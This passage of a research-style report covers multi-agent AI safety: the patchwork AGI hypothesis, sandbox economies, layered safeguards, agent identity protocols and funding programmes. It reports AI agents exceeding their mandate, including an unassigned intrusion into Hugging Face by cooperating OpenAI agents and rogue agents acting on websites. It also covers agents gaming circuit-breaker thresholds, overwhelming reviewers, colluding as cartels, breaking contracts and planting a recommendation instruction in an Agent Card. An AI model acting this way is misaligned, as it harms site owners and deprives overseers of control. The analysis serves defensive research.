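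An orchestrator, an agent or program that divides a job and assigns the parts, could speed this up further. A better orchestrator might combine existing skills, so a population's abilities could jump without any new model. In a theoretical model, *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) finds that an operator can push a population past such a threshold just by improving routing or reducing communication errors. Tests of the individual agents would not detect the change, which supports the weak claim about isolated testing. But if the agents are too weak, even the best orchestration cannot get the population to the threshold.

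Tomašev and colleagues think patchwork AGI could also arise without an orchestrator, if agents can find and buy each other's skills. The group could even hire people for narrow tasks, such as physical work. The paper would still count such a group as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the objectives.

### How anyone would recognise it

A company that builds an AGI can test it before release, but a patchwork AGI is never released as a single product, so there is no set point at which to test it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects. To confirm that no member can solve them alone, someone would have to run each one separately on the same tasks, with the same tools and budget. OpenAI could do this with its own agents, but nobody could require it for agents that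 belong to a thousand different principals.

It would be easier to track the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents complete, and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. A rise in how often they do would be a warning even if nobody could say where AGI begins. This is useful because *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests that the change to AGI may be gradual.

They would also look for stable, dense sub-networks that might act as "intelligence cores". The density of a network is the share of possible pairs that are in contact. In a market of 10,000 agents with 100 contacts each, the density is 1%. If 50 of those agents each have contact with 40 of the other 49, the density within that group is 82%, so the group should stand out.

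A busy supply chain could look the same, though. Agents that coordinate through a shared file would not appear on the map unless it counted files as links. Operators can also copy, delete and restart agents, which makes it hard to tell whether a group is stable.

### Sandbox economies

The plan would have agents trade inside a specially built market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) had described such markets three months earlier. It defines a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with each other. Somebody may create one intentionally, or it may arise as people adopt agents. Its permeability is how much events inside it can affect the outside world, and vice versa.

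By this definition, Magentic Marketplace was an intentional and impermeable economy, because its customers and restaurants were synthetic. Project Deal was intentional but permeable, because people exchanged real belongings. Agents shopping on the open web belong to a spontaneous and highly permeable economy, the kind *Virtual Agent Economies* predicts unless someone intervenes.

Agents in a fully permeable economy are taking part in the human one, so the word "sandbox" means little there. A fully sealed economy would be useful only for experiments. The paper therefore discusses designs in between, such as a separate currency for agents. If two assistants are trying to book the same holiday accommodation, one could give way in return for credit and spend it later on a request that matters more to its user. Limits on converting the currency into ordinary money could stop a crash among agents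 from spreading directly to people's bank accounts.

Agents would still be unequal if they used a separate currency. The paper predicts that assistants will make negotiation faster and more frequent, as trading programs did for trading, and that this will favor users with better models and more computing power. Project Deal found a similar advantage, on a small scale, for Opus users over Haiku users.

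### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any one safeguard to be enough, so they combine many in four layers.

| Layer | Purpose | Main components |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Set the rules by which agents deal with each other | Insulation, taxes and rewards, tamper-proof logs, circuit breakers, identity, reputation, contracts, limited permissions, filters for malicious text, caps on capability |
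| Baseline agent safety | Admit only agents that meet a minimum standard | Resistance to attack, reliable shutdown, containment, alignment, interpretability |
| Monitoring and oversight | Find new problems as they develop | Risk indicators, independent human overseers, detection of emerging AGI, simulated attacks, tools for investigating incidents |
| Regulation | Apply authority from outside the market | Liability, standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international agreements, protection against capture |

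"Distributional AGI Safety" gives the most attention to market design. It proposes insulating agents, so that they reach outside data only through approved gateways and a person checks their payments, code or messages before these affect the real world. Identity and reputation systems would connect each agent's actions to a legal owner, and circuit breakers could raise fees or halt trading if activity surged.

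The market would also charge agents for harm they cause to others, as a pollution tax does. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with repetitive text makes it slower and less accurate for everyone. The database could compare each new entry with the existing ones and charge a high fee for an entry that is 95% redundant.

A small charge per interaction could discourage spam. At a tenth of a cent per request, the 2.4 million requests in Anthropic's queue experiment would have cost $2,400, or about $20 for each accepted job. The agents would probably have sent fewer requests if their instructions gave them a reason to save money.

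Safety checks take time and computing power, so careless agents could undercut careful ones. "Distributional AGI Safety" proposes safety certificates that let an agent charge more. These would work against the selection pressure towards unsafe behaviour only if they are accurate, and the paper acknowledges that the risks of a complex task can't always be estimated in advance.

The plan would divide the market into smaller markets with barriers between them to limit sudden gains in capability. An agent that runs code could reach an agent that holds data only through a slow, monitored gateway. The market could also quarantine an agent that created new agents too quickly or suddenly did much better on standard tests.

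The requirements for individual agents are mostly familiar from other safety research, but groups add some complications. If an agent has delegated work to others, shutting it down is not enough, so the market has to track and stop those tasks too. CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, controls where data can go and blocks any transfer that breaks its rules, even if an injection fools the model.

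Monitoring has to account for agents that adapt to it. If a circuit breaker triggers at 1,000 transactions a minute, agents may learn to stop at 999. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose keeping the triggers secret, changing them, and running simulated attacks against whole groups of agents.

The regulatory layer borrows from company law, which can hold a firm responsible for what its employees do together. Insurers could charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them. The analogy with a firm works best when a group has one owner. If agents with 50 different owners jointly cause a loss, there is no single firm to hold responsible, and a court would have to divide the liability or treat the group as a legal entity that nobody intended to create.

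Tomašev and colleagues argue that a patchwork of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe interactions between agents more easily than a model's internal reasoning. This seems right for a market that records every exchange, but less convincing if agents can also communicate outside it, by email or by editing the same public file.

### Who could insulate agents that already use the open internet?

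Insulation comes first in the plan, but nobody has the authority to impose it on the whole internet. *Virtual Agent Economies* acknowledges that permeability depends on many people's choices and no single actor controls it. A shop that restricted its agent to a sealed market could lose customers to shops that did not. This is the dilemma the two companies with the slow database faced, with far more players.

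The default in late 2026 is the opposite, since Shopify opened its merchants' checkouts to agents without asking each shop. Agents also act on sites whose owners never agreed to it. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that independent researchers found a dozen more sites where agents apparently built by OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions. Some of the agents had posted messages and shared data to communicate with each other.

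Protecting particular systems is more practical than confining every agent. A bank can refuse transfers from agents without an approved owner, and a hospital can require all agents to use one gateway to its records. *Virtual Agent Economies* expects rules to differ by sector, with stricter testing where the risks are higher. Protecting only some systems would leave email, forums and many code repositories open, but it could prevent some of the worst outcomes without everyone's agreement.

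The need for human approval also limits the plan. A group of about 10,000 agents described in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) sent 2.7 million messages in 88 hours. If a reviewer needed 30 seconds per message, approving them all would take about 256 people working at once. If only one message in a hundred had an effect outside the group and needed approval, three reviewers would be enough. The plan therefore depends on sorting the consequential actions from the rest. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers.

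### Do the layers fail independently?

Tomašev and colleagues say the layers would be robust enough if their failures were largely uncorrelated. For example, if each of the four layers misses 10% of harmful events and they fail independently, the probability that all four miss the same event is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that in 2% of events a common fault, such as a corrupted log, disables all four layers at once. For each layer still to miss 10% overall, it has to miss about 8.2% of the other events. The probability that all four fail is then

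0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082⁴ ≈ 0.02.

Harmful events now get through about 200 times as often, although each layer performs as well as before when tested alone. A fifth layer that relied on the same log would hardly help. In this example, the correlation between any two layers is about 0.18, lower than the 0.26 that Gorbett and colleagues measured between models from different families.

Several of the plan's safeguards share points of failure. Its monitoring systems use the market's records, which investigators and courts would also need to assign liability. A false identity would undermine reputation, permissions and insurance at once. AI systems would also judge whether agents had fulfilled their contracts and help people oversee the agents, so an error common to many models could affect both the agents and the systems that supervise them.

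"Distributional AGI Safety" describes a related danger, which it calls capture. Whoever controlled the market's central infrastructure, whether a company or the patchwork AGI itself, could disable the safeguards or turn them against others. Independent records would help. For instance, payment companies could keep their own accounts of transactions and compare them with the market's log. This would cost more and expose more private data, but it would improve the plan's reliability more than adding safeguards that rely on one shared log.

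### Are single agents still patchy?

The hypothesis assumes that individual agents have large gaps in their abilities. As evidence, the paper cites the time horizons of AI models on software tasks, which were under 3 hours for most models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

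The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the ninefold increase is only a rough estimate. But the increase still makes the financial report a dated example. A single agent with a search tool, a document reader and a way to run code can now do all the work that the paper divides among four.

Single agents are still better at some kinds of work than others. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article contrasts these tasks, which require judgement, with coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can more easily train models to improve.

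This unevenness gives the hypothesis limited support, because a group can make up for a missing ability only if at least one member has it. If every available model has poor judgement, connecting a thousand of them may not help, and people would have to supply the good judgement.

The hypothesis looks stronger if the agents differ in access as well as skill. A bank's agent has account records, a laboratory's agent can order experiments, and a shipping company's agent can send a parcel. These differences come from ownership and permission, so better models do not remove them. A group of equally capable agents with different owners could therefore do things that no member could do alone. Tomašev and colleagues allow for this by including agents' tools and access in their definition, although most of their argument is about skills.

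### Large groups with one operator

The most impressive evidence of collective capability comes from groups of agents that belong to a single company. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for about 90 years. They proved that a fluid that starts out smooth can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, even though viscosity tends to slow it down. The effort cost millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

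The group was very different from the patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues describe. Its roughly 10,000 agents ran on one expensive internal model, not on many cheap specialised ones. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to different subgroups, moved agents from other problems to this one, and passed useful findings between subgroups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* likewise reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents.

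OpenAI gives no comparison with a single agent, so it is hard to tell how much the cooperation contributed. Suppose a lone agent had a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding the proof. Then 10,000 agents that never communicated would have a chance of

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000,

or about 99.3%, that at least one succeeded. A group can therefore look brilliant merely because it makes many attempts. Cooperation probably did matter here, since the successful group built on other groups' findings, but only a test without communication could show how much.

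Speed may matter as much to safety as this distinction does. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they did as much work as one agent could do in about 100 years. A group that can finish such a project in four days has a dangerous or useful ability in practice, even if one agent could eventually have finished it alone.

In a similar example from mathematics, Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 of the company's agents, using an early version of that model, took 30 hours to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, one that a computer can check line by line. Dozens of agents on an earlier model had needed 11 days for the first such proof. The later team was about nine times faster, but it had both more agents and a better model, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

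Formal proofs are unusually well suited to large groups of agents because a computer can check each step, so an agent can use another's work without trusting it. A shop's agent has no comparable way to verify that a supplier will deliver on time. Anthropic observes that agents work well together when they can treat each other as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must deal with long-lived peers that have their own goals. Agents with different owners will often have to deal with such peers.

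Researchers disagree about how much to expect from groups of agents. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that dividing tasks among agents with different strengths is a foreseeable path to AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers groups a plausible route from AGI to superintelligence, but calls it an open question how much copies of the same language model gain from working together. The mathematical results make some gain likely, at least where a computer can check the work.

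### The Hugging Face incident

Unlike the mathematical projects, an incident in July 2026 showed that agents can organise themselves without being asked. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them came to share a message board, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face that nobody had assigned, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). OpenAI operated all of these agents.

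The agents divided up the work and offered each other help. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that by pooling their efforts, they could do well beyond what one agent might have achieved. This is the best evidence so far that a capable group can form spontaneously. The group was still a long way from patchwork AGI, because its abilities were in one field and its agents had similar training and tasks. Agents from different companies would have less reason to help each other, although a common goal or a payment could motivate them.

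The investigation also gives some idea of how hard the plan's oversight would be. Outside investigators spent six days on a small part of the episode and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. Axios reports that those agents sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong. Anyone investigating a population of agents with different owners would have the same difficulty, and would first have to persuade many of those owners to hand over their records.

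### When a group counts as one agent

A group can be highly capable without having goals of its own, as most markets are. The difference matters for safety because a group with goals may resist attempts to stop it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test based on behaviour. A group counts as a collective agent if we can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal.

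They illustrate this with a common method of training AI in which an actor component chooses actions and a critic component predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to get high predictions, and the critic tries to predict accurately. Neither tries to maximise the reward itself, but the pair behaves as if it did. An inspector who examined the two components' goals separately could miss the pair's goal.

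The definition needs a restriction, because anything counts as rational if every outcome satisfies its goal. Without one, a rock could count as an agent whose goal is satisfied wherever it lies. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the agent's behaviour change in at least some circumstances.

By this test, the agents in the Hugging Face incident seem to have only partly formed a collective agent. Some stopped working on their own tasks and looked for ways to help the group, as expected if they shared a goal. Others interfered with each other's work, and some refused to take part. But OpenAI's account only describes what happened. A proper test would compare how well one shared goal predicts the agents' actions with how well many separate goals do.

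The plan's search for dense sub-networks would not show whether a group of agents has a goal, since a busy market and a collective agent can have the same pattern of contacts. Tomašev and colleagues would also look for resource accumulation and sudden improvements, but a successful company's agents might show both. An overseer could test for a goal by changing the group's circumstances, for example by closing one route to a resource, and observing whether the members jointly find another. This is feasible in a sandbox with one operator, but much harder on the open internet, where no one could close the route for every agent.

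## Identity, reputation and contracts for agents: A2A and ARIA's Scaling Trust

The market that Tomašev and colleagues propose relies on systems for agent identity, reputation and contracts, and developers have so far built only parts of these. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls such systems agent infrastructure, meaning shared technical systems outside the agents that link actions to someone responsible, shape how agents deal with each other, and help to detect and undo harm.

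### One deal, three firms

Suppose a furniture maker's agent must ship 40 tables from Leeds to Hamburg by Friday for at most £3,000. A freight company's agent quotes £2,800 and passes the customs paperwork to a customs broker's agent. All three agents communicate through A2A, which covers the early steps of the deal much better than the later ones.

| Step | What A2A provides | What it leaves out |
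|---|---|---|
| Proving identity | A public description of the agent, which its owner may sign | Proof that the description is true |
| Showing authority | Standard logins between an agent and the one that calls it | Where a forwarded request began, and what that firm authorised |
| Committing | A task that an agent can accept or reject | A binding duty to finish it |
| Recording | The status of each task | A shared account of what each agent did |
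| Settling a dispute | Nothing | Rules, a judge and a way to enforce the result |

Some of these omissions are deliberate. A2A lets agents work together without revealing their reasoning, memory or tools. A freight company would be unlikely to join if it had to show customers how it sets prices. But the furniture maker then can't check what happens to its data once the freight company's agent has it.

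*A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found 11 weaknesses in version 1.0 of the A2A specification that would remain even if everyone followed its rules and turned on every optional protection. It found them by converting the specification into a formal model.

### Identity: who published the card?

Under A2A, an agent describes itself in an Agent Card, a file at a standard address on its owner's website. The card lists the agent's name, skills, contact address and login methods. Another agent can read the card and decide whether to send the agent work, with no person involved.

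The freight company can sign its card. The signature shows that the holder of a particular key published the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the company owns any lorries. Signing is also optional. In AG2, a framework for building agents, publishers have to turn on signing and readers have to turn on signature checking separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*.

In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) checked the standard address on 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards, about one in every 116,000. The count omits agents that firms list in private registries or connect by hand, so A2A may be much more common inside business networks than on the open web.

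Two people read all 310 cards and judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent and included an instruction that it "should be the top recommendation". A firm can have a separate model screen cards before its agent reads them. In this sample, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards but also flagged 14 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged nearly half of the harmless ones, which would shut out many honest firms. The people and the models judged only what the cards said, so they would have missed a plausible false claim about lorries.

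### Authority: who asked, and may they?

A2A shows each agent only which agent called it. If the customs broker's agent needs access to the furniture maker's customs account, its request goes back through the freight company's agent, and the protocol doesn't show the furniture maker who made it. An employee who approves the request could be giving access to anyone further down the chain.

Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed record of the original principal and every intermediate agent, plus credentials that work only for one named agent. They reported this weakness and one other to A2A's maintainers, who are working with them on changes to the specification.

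The freight company also can't tell from the caller's identity whether the caller is allowed to spend £2,800. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (September 2025) adds signed records of the purchases a customer has authorised. The firms would have to agree on their own form of proof for other promises, such as a delivery date.

### Why a bad reputation may not stick

A freight company that lost one load in ten would soon run out of customers, and its managers could not easily start again under a new name. An agent's owner can rename it in seconds, delete it, run fifty copies under different names, or merge its memory into another agent. The owner can just as easily put a cheaper model behind a trusted name, so that the agent's good record describes a model it no longer uses. Reid and colleagues conclude that deterrents such as dismissal and liability do not apply to agents themselves.

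A reputation is worth protecting only if it is expensive to replace. Suppose an established agent earns £200 a job, and newcomers earn £80 less until they have completed 50 jobs. Starting again costs £4,000, plus a few pounds for a domain name. An owner who cared only about money would steal a £5,000 load but not a £3,000 one. The market could deter the larger theft by treating newcomers worse, but that would also harm honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) makes this point about online markets.

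One owner can also run many agents that recommend each other. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that one party can practically always pose as many unless a central authority vouches for identities. Moltbook has an average of 88 accounts per owner, which shows how easy this can be.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed giving every running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information about the whole system. Similarly, in aviation, an identifier picks out one particular Boeing 747, and investigators can also look up the record of the type. People could use an agent's ID to find its safety certificates, its past incidents and someone able to shut it down. The proposal is aimed mainly at agents that can do a lot of damage, for example by moving money or contacting people.

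*Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds identity binding, which ties an agent to a legally accountable person or company. If customers rate the freight company instead of its agent, the company can't escape bad ratings by deleting the agent. A fraudster can still set up shell companies, but these cost more than copies of a program. Reid and colleagues describe identity as one of the foundations that other safeguards need, and they list identity standards among the remaining gaps.

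### Making a promise binding

On Thursday another customer offers the freight company's agent £4,000 for the same lorry. Current models might well accept. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that language-model agents broke contracts when it was convenient. They also gained less from their contracts than a simple rule that makes gradual concessions, and they left out terms for things that might go wrong, such as a closed port. The study concludes that institutions will need to give agents real incentives to keep their promises, because the agents' principals might also be happy to profit from breaking them.

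A deposit is one such incentive. The freight company would gain £1,200 by switching customers, so a £1,500 deposit, forfeited if it delivers late, would make switching unprofitable.

Agents may be able to set this up themselves. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes agents that negotiated agreements and wrote them as smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. In the freight deal, the program would hold the £2,800 and the deposit, and pay both to the freight company if the tables arrived on time.

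Marro's claim that such systems "cannot be undermined" is too strong. In 2016 an attacker took more than $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, by exploiting a flaw in its code. A program on a blockchain also can't detect that 40 tables have reached Hamburg. A driver, a warehouse or a sensor has to report it, and both firms have to trust the report. And code can't interpret a term like "reasonable delay" the way a judge could. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) therefore studies agents that negotiate in several forms of contract, from ordinary language to code.

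### Programs that read each other

In theory, agents could make binding promises without deposits if they could read each other's code. Tennenholtz showed how in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Take the two companies that could flood a shared database or hold back, a prisoner's dilemma. Each now submits a program that can read the other program before it acts. Company A submits this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, flood.*

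If company B submits the same text, both programs hold back and each company gets 3. Otherwise, A's program floods and B gets at most 1. Neither company can gain by changing its program, so cooperation is stable even if they never meet again.

The rule is brittle, because both programs would flood if B's programmer wrote the same instruction in slightly different words. In later work, including Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), each program simulates the other and copies its choice instead of comparing texts. To keep two such programs from simulating each other forever, each has a small probability *ε* of holding back without simulating the other. If *ε* is 5%, the chain ends after 20 simulations on average. An opponent that always floods gets 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, or 1.2 on average, so it would do better to hold back and get 3.

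Language models fit this scheme badly. Two agents that run on the same model are not the same program, because their instructions and memories also determine what they do. The furniture maker's instructions include its £3,000 limit, which it wants to keep secret from the freight company. Even if it published everything, nobody could predict a large model's choices by reading its billions of parameters.

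The freight company could instead run a copy of the furniture maker's agent to see how it behaves. But models can behave differently when they detect a test, and their answers vary from run to run. The copy would also let the freight company try thousands of messages in private until it found one that persuaded the agent to accept a higher price. Finally, the furniture maker would have to prove that the agent it showed is the one it uses. Secure hardware can provide some evidence of that.

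A more practical arrangement lets the models negotiate freely and then write the promise as a short program that both firms can read, as Marro's agents did.

### Who pays when no single agent is at fault?

Suppose the tables arrive on Monday. The freight company blames late customs papers, and the broker blames wrong weights from the freight company, each citing its own log. Both logs could be genuine, or either firm could have edited its own. If each agent had signed every message and kept the other's signatures, neither firm could later deny what its agent had sent. The firms could keep the messages private until a dispute arose.

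A2A does not help resolve the dispute. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the protocol treats agents as peers only in a technical sense and cannot impose obligations on the companies behind them. Ordinary contract law still applies to those companies. A firm that promised delivery by Friday is usually liable for missing the date even if nobody was careless. The furniture maker can therefore claim from the freight company, which can try to recover the money from the broker.

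The agents can't be liable, because they are not legal persons and own nothing. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Outsiders who have no contract with any of the firms are in a worse position. For example, a customs office's server might handle 1,000 requests a minute. If 60 firms each send 20 a minute through their agents, the total of 1,200 stalls the server, and an importer's fish spoils on the dock. Courts usually ask whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Removing any one firm would still leave 1,180 requests, so each firm can truthfully say that the fish would have spoiled anyway. No firm was obviously careless either, since 20 requests a minute is modest.

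Courts have sometimes relaxed this test, as they did for workers whom several employers had exposed to asbestos. Without such an exception, the importer would probably bear the loss. Legislators could change that by making firms liable for their agents regardless of fault, or by requiring insurance. The operator of a shared system could also charge for each request and use the money to compensate victims. All of these measures require a record of whose agents sent what, so liability also depends on identity.

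### What changes at a company's boundary

Most of these problems would disappear if one company owned all three agents. Reid and colleagues examine four practices that get harder when agents interact:

- attribution, or working out whose actions caused an outcome
- authorisation, or making sure that each agent acts within a mandate from its principal
- oversight, or letting people follow what agents do and intervene
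- evaluation, or checking that the agents and the whole system are fit for purpose

Inside one company, a manager has the authority to do all four, and the company can trust the agents because it knows where they came from.

If the firms instead met on a freight exchange, the operator could check every member's identity, keep a common log and test agents before admitting them. The furniture maker would also have somebody to complain to. On the open internet, nobody vouches for anyone, so Reid and colleagues recommend starting from distrust. A firm has to verify each interaction and limit the damage each one could do.

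According to Reid and colleagues, a firm moves from one setting to another by choosing where to deploy its agents, not by acquiring better technology. A cautious furniture maker can stay on the exchange. Some established practices carry over, such as having one employee order a service and another approve the payment, but those that rely on people keeping pace with events do not.

The exchange is probably the easiest place to make the deal safely, but its operator sees every price, sets the fees and can shut a firm out. If most agents' business went through a few such operators, those operators would have a lot of power over everyone else.

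### ARIA's Scaling Trust

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, wants to make such operators less necessary. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the thesis for a programme of the same name, proposes infrastructure for agents to make contracts "securely, programmatically, at scale, and without intermediaries". It uses "contract" broadly enough to include security protocols. The thesis argues that if agents can find each other, negotiate and verify promises directly, the result could be many agents that each hold their own user's private information, instead of a few platforms that see everything.

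The programme concentrates on coordination and leaves alignment and intelligence to the rest of the industry. ARIA believes that it can make progress even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. Because this approach does not rely on agents having good dispositions, it suits a population that nobody has vetted.

Its main tools are secure hardware and cryptography that can compute with data while keeping it secret. ARIA considers secure hardware practical today but with weaker guarantees, and the cryptography still too slow for many uses. One proposed application is verifiable forgetting, in which a lender could prove that it had deleted an applicant's financial history after making a decision. In another, a delivery vehicle's agent would pay residents' agents a small pollution fee for using their street.

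Suppose that in the freight deal, the furniture maker would pay up to £3,000 and the freight company would accept as little as £2,600. A joint computation could show both sides that a deal is possible without revealing either limit. If it also set the price halfway between the limits, at £2,800, each side could work out the other's limit from the price and its own. Keeping the limits secret also doesn't stop the agents from lying about them. The furniture maker could enter £2,800 as its limit and pay only £2,700.

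Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this problem is general. When the two sides' limits are private and may not leave room for a deal, no voluntary scheme can make both sides honest and complete every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. This would remain true even if the agents were more intelligent. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tests whether a layer of checks on top of A2A could recover some of the guarantees of classical theory without retraining the models.

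### Money, projects and results so far

Scaling Trust has a budget of £49.8 million. About £10 million over three years is for the Arena, a public competition to test the programme's tools, according to ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026). The tentative plan was to award £250,000 in prizes each quarter and a £1 million grand prize each season.

The Arena will be a physical space in the UK where agents run small businesses that trade, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will try to run successful businesses, and others will earn rewards for exposing weaknesses. ARIA had planned to launch it in October 2026, but its *Scaling Trust* page now gives early 2027. One of the builders is Andon Labs, which also runs the simulated vending business Vending-Bench.

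ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) sought 4–6 teams for tooling, and 4–12 teams and three research centres for theory, with grants from £100,000 to £3 million. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven tooling projects and mentions two theory teams. The tooling projects include a centre for cryptographic trust infrastructure led from Cambridge, Marro's work on automated protocol design, and watermarks in robots' movements that would help certify the robots' behaviour. One theory team works on models that produce checkable proofs along with their answers. Theory has started more slowly than planned, and ARIA is still seeking the three research centres through a rolling call, according to its *Scaling Trust* funding page. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 call also offers funding for agent infrastructure.

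Scaling Trust has few results yet. Fourteen short exploratory projects finished in February 2026, including Marro's on contracts. Marro reports in an interview that two agents can negotiate and enforce a contract, but gives no success rates. The next step is to try this with 10, 100 or 1,000 agents. Until the Arena opens, nobody will have tested the programme's tools against a large number of hostile strangers, the situation the tools are meant for.

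### Privacy, central control and lock-in

An ID that ties every action to a legal person would also create a detailed record of what people do through their agents. People should be able to have an agent ask a clinic about an embarrassing illness without giving their name. An agent could present a credential that proves only one relevant fact, such as that its owner is an insured carrier. The credential's issuer would keep the owner's name and reveal it only under a court order. This would protect people's privacy from the businesses they deal with, but a careless or abusive issuer could still leak or misuse their names. ARIA acknowledges that making the world easier for agents to verify could invite new surveillance.

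Whoever issues IDs can also refuse or cancel them. Douceur's argument implies that issuers are hard to do without, which is a serious problem for contracts without intermediaries. Having several competing issuers would reduce each one's power to exclude agents, as it does with the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. But the system would then be only as reliable as its least reliable issuer. In 2011 an intruder broke into the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and created a false certificate for Google, which browsers accepted.

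With cryptography, firms can probably avoid trusting a platform with their data and money, but they would still need someone to confirm who the other party is and whether the tables arrived. ARIA's plan therefore seems more likely to lead to smaller intermediaries with narrower jobs than to no intermediaries at all, which would still help pluralism.

Lock-in is a risk even with open standards. No single company owns A2A, but a freight company with 5,000 good reviews on one exchange can't easily take them to another. Signed reviews that any exchange could read would help, though an exchange has little reason to offer them. Early design choices are also hard to reverse. If thousands of firms build on a version of A2A that doesn't preserve the identity of the original principal, a later fix will protect only chains of agents that have all adopted it.

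The most awkward objection is that binding promises also help cartels. In the earlier pricing example, twelve sellers could not keep the price at 20, because each earned only 25 a round and could earn almost 300 by undercutting the others. If each seller deposited 275 in a smart contract and lost it for cutting the price, undercutting would no longer be profitable, even in a single round. Encryption could hide the agreement from a regulator. ARIA's open questions include the danger that agents who learn cryptography will "collude and cartelise against humans". A contract system could refuse such agreements only if an intermediary could read them.

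## The 2026 research call: four lines of work on agent populations

In June 2026 ARIA also joined Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, in a broader call for research proposals on agent populations, worth up to $10 million. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supports the call. The main reason for the call, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), is that new behaviour can emerge suddenly when large groups of agents interact, and that researchers lack the tools to predict, measure or monitor it.

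### Money, conditions and awards

Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for an exploratory project, or up to $1 million for a more ambitious one, over one or two years. The fund could therefore pay for about ten projects at the higher limit or 33 at the lower one. Universities and non-profit organisations from any country could apply, while companies could take part but not lead, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. Applications closed in August, and the funders expected to name the recipients in autumn 2026. No public list of awards had appeared by early December.

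Three documents inspired the call: ARIA's thesis for Scaling Trust, the survey of multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues, and *Distributional AGI Safety*, which proposed the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Each came from one of the funders. This is common in research funding, but it means the call does not independently support the documents' claims.

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out four lines of research: testbeds, the science of agent networks, agent infrastructure, and oversight. The funders emphasize testbeds because the other three depend on them. For example, two teams can't compare their methods for detecting collusion unless they can try them on the same population of agents.

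### Testbeds: many agents or realistic ones

A testbed is a simulated environment in which researchers can run a population of agents, change something and run it again. The challenge is to build one whose agents behave enough like a real population for the results to be informative. The funders want agents that run on the most capable models and interact over long periods, with realistic tools, memories, budgets and ways to communicate. The testbed also has to be secure, so that researchers can study dangerous group behaviour without releasing it.

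Magentic Marketplace is probably the best existing example for markets. Its larger version had 400 agents, but its businesses could not learn. Anthropic's agents had real computers and a shared code repository, but the company did not publish its code. A project under the call might build a marketplace in which 1,000 agents on models from several developers trade for ten simulated days. A good result would be for two independent teams to test the same circuit breaker there and reach the same conclusion.

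Such a population would be expensive to run. If each agent takes 200 steps a day, a run has 2 million steps. It would cost $100,000 with a leading model at 5 cents a step, or $2,000 with a small model at 0.1 cents a step. A team with $500,000 for computing could afford five runs with the leading model or 250 with the small one.

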